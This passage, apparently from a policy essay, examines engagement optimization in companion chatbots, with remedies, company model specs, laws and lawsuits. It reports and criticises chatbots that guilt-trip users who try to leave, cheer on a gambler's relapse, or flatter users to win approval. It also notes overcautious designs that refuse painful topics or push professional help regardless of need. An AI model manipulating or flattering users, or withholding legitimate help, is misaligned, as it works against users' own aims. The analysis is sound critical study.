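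According to Bhargava and Velasquez, designers adapted techniques from gambling machines for computer games and then for websites. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to any harm also resembles these industries' appeals to users' responsibility, though the resemblance doesn't make the argument false.

Unlike cigarettes, chatbots have many valuable uses, and nobody has shown that they harm regular users at anything like the rate that cigarettes do. In one respect, though, a chatbot company may have less of an excuse than a cigarette maker in 1960, who could not know that a particular customer had decided to quit the week before. A chatbot may have a user's decision to quit stored in its memory.

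A California jury recently held Meta and Google liable for fueling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms (Lawson, *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy*). The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for how hard its product is to stop using. But because the addiction began in childhood, the case doesn't settle whether an adult's consent would be a defence.

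### Five questions to ask about a design

The table applies these arguments to three cases. An erotic chatbot writes explicit scenes for adults who ask for them, is open about what it is, and stops when they want to stop. A companion chatbot tells users it will be hurt if they leave. A third chatbot encourages a gambler to try to win back the night's losses, even though it has stored the gambler's request for help to stop gambling.

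| Question | Frank erotic chatbot | Guilt-inducing farewell | Cheering on a relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask for this while able to make a real choice? | Yes | No, they asked to leave | They asked, but possibly under compulsion |
| Would it still work if the company explained why the chatbot does it? | Yes | Probably much less well | Probably much less well |
| Does it work by playing on a weakness? | Not for most users | Yes, on guilt | Yes, on the urge to chase losses |
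| Did the user's own aims count when the company chose or trained the behavior? | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Did the company know about the problem, or should it have? | It should watch for compulsive use | Yes, at least since the 2025 audit | Yes, if it trained on users' approval after 2024 |

The first four questions help establish whether a design is exploitative, and the last concerns how much the company is to blame. One bad answer isn't conclusive. A surprise party, for example, works only if nobody tells the guest of honor in advance, but it isn't exploitative.

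Adult consent is a sound defence of an openly erotic chatbot. Some users may regret using it, and some partners may object, but the company gives adults what they asked for without taking advantage of them. The defence would fail if the company trained the chatbot to become affectionate just before a payment screen, or kept whichever version users found hardest to stop using.

Consent does not excuse the guilt-inducing farewell, even though it does little harm to most people. De Freitas and colleagues found that such replies kept users for an average of 26 extra seconds. At that rate, a company that used them in a million farewells a day would take more than 7,000 hours a day from people who had just said they wanted to leave. Some users may want a clingy character, but the company can let them choose one and still have it accept a real goodbye.

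The hardest case is a chatbot that cheers on a gambler's relapse. The gambler had asked for help to stop but also asked for a plan, so the company can say that it respected an adult's request. Knox and colleagues compare serving only a person's immediate desire to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but is trying to quit. A friend who did this once might just be weak or kind, but a company does something worse if it knowingly keeps a chatbot that learned to do it because people trying to quit reward it.

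If the user instead enjoyed roulette and had never wanted to quit, the chatbot would not be working against their aims. It would still wrong them by telling them that doubling their stakes was a reliable way to recover their losses. They may be willing to lose money at roulette, but they haven't agreed to a risk that the chatbot has misrepresented.

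## Remedies and whether they are paternalistic

Several remedies change what the company does and leave users free to talk for as long as they like. For example, a company could fix the misleading roulette advice by training its chatbot to state the odds correctly, without restricting any player. Remedies that interrupt users, check their ages or block their access need a stronger justification.

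### Changing what the company rewards

The least restrictive remedy is for a company to stop using engagement to train its models or to choose between versions. At Chai, this would have meant dropping the label that counted a reply as a failure when the user left soon afterwards. The change would probably have been commercially viable, because in the company's thirty-day test, choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject produced most of the gain in retention without that label.

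A company that stops training its chatbot to maximize engagement still has to reward something, and rewarding thumbs-ups can teach the chatbot to respond approvingly to relapses. The company could instead ask a random sample of users, several weeks later, whether they were glad of a particular conversation, and train a reward model to predict their answers. A gambler might like an encouraging reply at 2 a.m. but wish a month later that the chatbot had explained the odds.

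Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton tested a related idea in 2025 with chatbots that advised shoppers. They collected ratings after simulating what happened when the shopper followed the advice, rather than as soon as the chatbot gave it. Chatbots trained on these later ratings helped people reach their goals better and left them more satisfied than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. Shopping is an easier case than companionship, though, because a shopper soon finds out whether a product has the features they wanted.

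Delayed ratings can also mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 users are still using a chatbot after a month, and 48 of them are glad they used it, compared with 10 of the 40 who left. A survey inside the app would show that 80% of users were glad, while the true figure is 58%. An attached user might also endorse every conversation, so a company would need to ask about sleep, money and time with friends as well.

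*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's intention to optimize replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording is more careful than a promise to ignore time altogether, since a student may benefit from a long session. But it leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial, and it doesn't mention return visits, the metric that helped the flattering GPT-4o update reach users.

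None of these changes overrides anyone's choice. Adults may talk to a chatbot all night, but they aren't entitled to have a company search for the replies most likely to keep them awake. If some people really want the most gripping roleplay, a company could offer it as a setting and explain how it tunes the roleplay.

### Goodbyes and limits that users set

A chatbot that accepts a goodbye is carrying out the user's choice. The company can train it on examples of plain farewells, stop counting the last replies before a user leaves as failures, and turn off notifications that ask the user to come back. Flourish gave no manipulative farewells in 200 tests, so companies can do this, and outsiders can check whether they have. The one necessary exception is a goodbye that sounds like a suicide note, in which case the chatbot should ask what the person means.

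Users can also restrict themselves. When Allcott and colleagues let people set daily limits on social media, most did so, and their use fell. A chatbot could offer limits on topics as well as time, so that a gambler could block help with betting plans but still get help with work.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, covers what should happen when a user wants to break a limit they set for themselves. In one example, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask once whether they want to make an exception, then place the order if they confirm, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking.

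Under OpenAI's general rule, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, so users can undo limits they set for themselves. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, so that undoing a limit takes considerable effort. One confirmation question may be enough for someone who forgot about the limit, but it will do little for a gambler who remembers it and types "yes" anyway.

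Delaying changes to a limit until the next day, as in the social media experiment, would be stronger than asking a single question, because present bias would do less damage. A chatbot could let users choose between the question and the delay when they first set the limit, and keep crisis help available either way.

Such a lock restricts the person at 2 a.m., but they consented to it, so under Dworkin's conditions it is not paternalistic. It can still be a mistake, since someone who banned all talk of an ex-partner may need legal advice about them the next week, and a rigid lock would block it. People can also easily escape a lock by opening another chatbot, and many won't set one, as Acland and Chow found with players of an online game.

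### Break reminders

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's published example reminds users that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button offers a way to end the conversation or set a limit for the next day. The announcement gave no figures on how many people took a break.

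Gambling research suggests that few users would stop when shown a pop-up message. In 2014, Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a message that appeared after someone had played 1,000 online slot games in a row. After the website introduced it, about nine times as many players stopped at that point, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw the message.

Some laws require a different reminder, that the chatbot is not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that this could backfire. They say that most users already know, and that reminding lonely people that their companion can never be with them might make them feel worse. Their argument draws on earlier research into companion users, not a trial of the reminders. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came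 from an AI did not weaken its influence, which is another reason to doubt that the reminders would help.

A reminder that users can dismiss barely restricts them, so the main objection is that it may not work. It could also give a company an excuse, as "responsible gaming" messages did for casinos. To find out whether reminders work, a company could show them to a random half of the users who say they want to cut back, and measure whether that half cuts back more than the other half do. It could also test the timing, since a message that interrupts someone describing suicidal thoughts may feel like a rejection.

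### Crisis responses

When a user seems to be in danger, a company can train its model to respond differently, show a crisis line, or pass the conversation to a safer model. OpenAI did all three in 2025. In October, it estimated that its latest update had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations about suicide, self-harm and severe mental illness, and about 80% fewer in those showing emotional reliance. It also reported over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations.

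The last figure is hard to reconcile with the work of Moore and colleagues, who found that adding earlier messages made newer models less likely to discourage self-harm. The two tests used different conversations and standards, and OpenAI wrote its own standards. Its estimates are good evidence that its model improved by those standards, but they don't measure whether fewer people came to harm.

Soft paternalism supports intervening during a crisis, because a suicidal or psychotic person may not be choosing voluntarily. But it doesn't support every kind of intervention. Some families suing OpenAI want it to end a chat when someone discusses self-harm and to alert emergency contacts immediately, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Ending the chat might leave the person with nobody to talk to. An alert might save a life, but if the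 emergency contact is an abusive husband, it might also reveal what his wife has said about him.

False alarms make automatic alerts harder to defend. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector can't find a useful share of the people in danger without wrongly flagging some others. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very low error rate would trigger alerts about hundreds of thousands of people who were not in danger. Like Mill's bystander at the damaged bridge, a chatbot can first find out more, for instance by asking the person directly whether they plan to hurt themselves. It could also let adults name a contact in advance and decide what would trigger an alert, so the alert would be a limit they had set for themselves.

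### Age limits and bans

Mill's principle does not cover children, so a rule that keeps them away from erotic or romantic chatbots can be justified without a theory of when to override an adult's choices. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for Americans under 18 in late 2025. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes the company's decision to keep teenagers on ChatGPT with extra protections, including parental controls and notifications to parents that drew on advice from its expert council.

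Neither approach has strong evidence behind it yet. A ban prevents harm on the product that enforces it, but some teenagers will lie about their age or switch to another product, and others will lose a source of support. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could meet strict safety conditions. He argued that its broad restrictions might ban minors from using such products altogether.

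A ban on AI companions for adults would be hard paternalism, and the evidence doesn't come close to justifying it. Most people in the month-long trials changed little, and some users benefit a great deal. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but the participants were paid volunteers, and such a small effect is a reason to try a break rather than to force one on everybody.

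Regulators can instead ban a particular practice, such as chatbots telling users that they can't leave. The ban would apply to every adult's chatbot, but adults could still have a companion, a romance or even a jealous character who accepts a real goodbye.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both try to avoid flattery and paternalism. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". But it also distinguishes helping users from pleasing them, and asks Claude to care about their deeper interests. Another passage, quoted in Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's 'Constitution' with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, refers to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

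Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere.

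Anthropic also says it avoids some protective rules because of what Claude might learn from them. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs, which would lead to responses like the lecture to the gambler.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation and requires more than following instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In the new text, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also criticizes one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants",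 because this risks paternalism.

OpenAI says the model should help people reflect and then leave the decision to them. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as their decision. The new version of the manual also restricts flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a user may ask for a partisan view, but the model should not supply one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

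The earlier version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) contained a similar compromise, allowing the model to push back politely when a request ran against the user's interests while respecting their final decision. It also barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The model should explain both plans and point out that the free one may be enough.

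Both companies' rules favor a frank reply over an encouraging one. They could lead to different replies if the gambler heard the odds, confirmed that they wanted to continue, and asked for help sizing the next ten bets. OpenAI's rules lean toward helping then. Anthropic's give Claude more room to decline on the grounds that the help would not serve the person. This protects someone who is gambling compulsively, but it relies more on Claude's judgment about their life.

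Published rules matter only if the models follow them. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement in newer models, though a small part of this comes from judging old models by recent rules. It also acknowledges that its models don't fully comply, partly because training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the rules. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and promises to report failures when it releases new models.

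Tests like these would probably miss the most worrying behavior. A few short examples can show whether a model flatters an average user, but Williams and colleagues found that standard tests did not detect a chatbot that encouraged harm in only 2% of users. A better test would give the model a long history with a user who rewards flattery, then compare its replies with its replies to other users.

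The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product. Notifications, payment screens and the choice of which version to release can all encourage compulsive use, even if every reply follows the rules.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have started to regulate some of these matters directly. The table covers the main rules on companion chatbots and manipulative design.

| Law | Main requirements | Status |
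|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | A procedure for responding to suicidal users; a notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | A published procedure for suicidal users; a notice where people might mistake the chatbot for a human; break reminders every three hours for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
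| China's draft rules on human-like AI services | An easy way to leave; a reminder after two hours of continuous use; no designing for dependence | Out for public comment from December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities that causes significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned rules on addictive design, among other things | Public consultation in 2025 |

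The two American laws mostly require companies to provide information and follow crisis procedures, so they restrict adults very little. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, so it could also cover some assistant products. It lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

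Neither law does much about engagement optimization. An early version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. A company can comply with SB 243 by reminding a teenager to take a break every three hours, and still train its chatbot to keep the teenager coming back.

China's draft addressed the problem more directly. It would have barred providers from making dependence a design goal and required them to let users leave without obstruction. If a user stated an intention to commit suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also applied the state's controls on political content, so it had aims beyond protecting users' independence.

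Article 5 of the EU's AI Act resembles the philosophical account of exploitation. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether this list covers lonely adults. The EU can also use its Digital Services Act against large platforms. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, broke that law.

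ConsumerAffairs reported in December 2025 that President Trump planned an executive order to stop American states from regulating AI. The order he then signed set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

### Addictive design as a defect

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who says she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July Meta appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

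YouTube appealed less than a week later. Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) reports that one of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is not a social media platform. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial began. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app.

The woman's lawyers targeted the platforms' design because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from responsibility for what their users post. They argued that infinite scroll and autoplay would encourage compulsive use whatever the videos showed.

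American law offers two main ways to make this argument. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under negligence, the basis of the Los Angeles verdict, the question is whether the company took reasonable care. Judges sometimes express this with a formula, on which a company is negligent if

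B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

Consider a hypothetical chatbot with a million users, where one user in 100,000 suffers $500,000 of harm each year because the chatbot urges them to stay when they say goodbye. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If stopping this would cost $100,000, the company is clearly negligent. If the same harm came instead from the chatbot's memory, and removing memory would cost other users $8 million in lost benefits, the company would have a good defence. It would lose that defence if there were a cheaper precaution, such as letting people delete what the chatbot remembers.

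Used this way, the theory isn't especially paternalistic. It counts the benefits willing users would lose, and it usually lets companies sell products with obvious dangers, such as kitchen knives. The dangers of engagement optimization are less obvious, because users can't see which replies the company tested or why it chose the one it did.

The theory is in one respect easier to apply to chatbots. Their replies come from the company's own model, so the company will find it harder to present them as other people's content under Section 230. But the theory is also harder to apply because a chatbot's words are much of its design. A company can remove autoplay from a feed without removing any videos, but to stop a companion chatbot from pleading with users, it has to change what the chatbot says.

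A federal judge in Florida faced this difficulty in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She allowed the product liability claims to continue so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the boy's mother had also sued, agreed to settle this case and others from families in several states on undisclosed terms. The courts therefore did not reach a final decision in these cases on whether a companion's design can be defective.

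The Los Angeles verdict doesn't supply one either. It concerned social media, its plaintiff was a child when the harm began, and an appeal court may overturn it. Still, lawyers in thousands of similar pending cases now have a theory that at least one jury has accepted. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case that state prosecutors brought over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

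### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe but designed it to be agreeable and engaging in ways that led it to reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

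Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, makes the allegation closest to engagement optimization. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Mayes claims that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors". The public evidence shows only that OpenAI tracked return visits and released a flattering model that did well on that measure, not that anyone tried to cause compulsive use or targeted children. The states may be able to obtain internal records that would settle the matter.

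OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models. OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" industry-wide policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes this as a way for states to act without waiting for federal AI rules. Nebraska also cites a state law on designing online services for children (*Eight US States Sue OpenAI*, The Free Press Journal). One advantage of a deception claim is that the states generally need to prove only that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Another is that the claim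 doesn't override anyone's choice, since people choose better when companies tell them the truth about a product.

The states' other main claim, that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, may be harder to win. States used the same theory against opioid makers with mixed results, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models share human values, a demand that has little to do with compulsive use.

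### Objections to regulation

The main legal objection to these remedies in the United States is free speech. A rule about what a chatbot may say could restrict the company's speech and stop users from reading what they want. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because games express ideas, as books do. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

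The risk of paternalism varies with the remedy. A rule against training on session length restricts no particular message, and a rule requiring a working exit button restricts no messages at all. A ban on "emotionally manipulative" replies would be far more dangerous, since it could cover a sad novel or an honest reproach. A novelist who wants a violent scene has good reason to prefer rules about training and design to a ban like this.

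Regulation could also deprive lonely adults of something valuable. A company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot colder with everyone or refuse to discuss anything painful, because it risks being sued when a user dies but not when it withholds comfort. The protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some people feel such a loss. Courts can reduce this danger by counting lost benefits as part of the burden of a precaution. Regulators could measure what happens both to people who lose access and to those who keep it.

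Age checks affect adults even when the rule protects only children. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them are minors. If the software mistakes 12% of the minors for adults, as OpenAI's reportedly once did, it will stop the other 88. If it also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 45 adults will have to prove their age, and they will make up about a third of the people it stops.

To prove their age, users may have to give a photo of their face or passport to an app in which they also confide their most private thoughts. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to challenge a decision about their age. A system that confirms only that someone is over 18, and then deletes the document, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

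Finally, users may move to products with fewer safeguards. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some people tried to build their own copies, and anyone with a good enough computer can run an open model that has no break reminders or crisis procedures. Products also differ widely in how safely they respond. In tests by Moore and colleagues, Grok 4.20 facilitated harm far more often than GPT-5.4.

Suppose a careful product harms 1% of its users and a careless one harms 5%. If a government bans the careful product, total harm will rise if more than 20% of its users switch to the careless one, even if those who give up chatbots come to no harm. The same reasoning applies to strict rules that only the largest companies obey. The danger is much smaller for a remedy such as having chatbots accept goodbyes, since few people would switch apps because their chatbot lets them leave without arguing.
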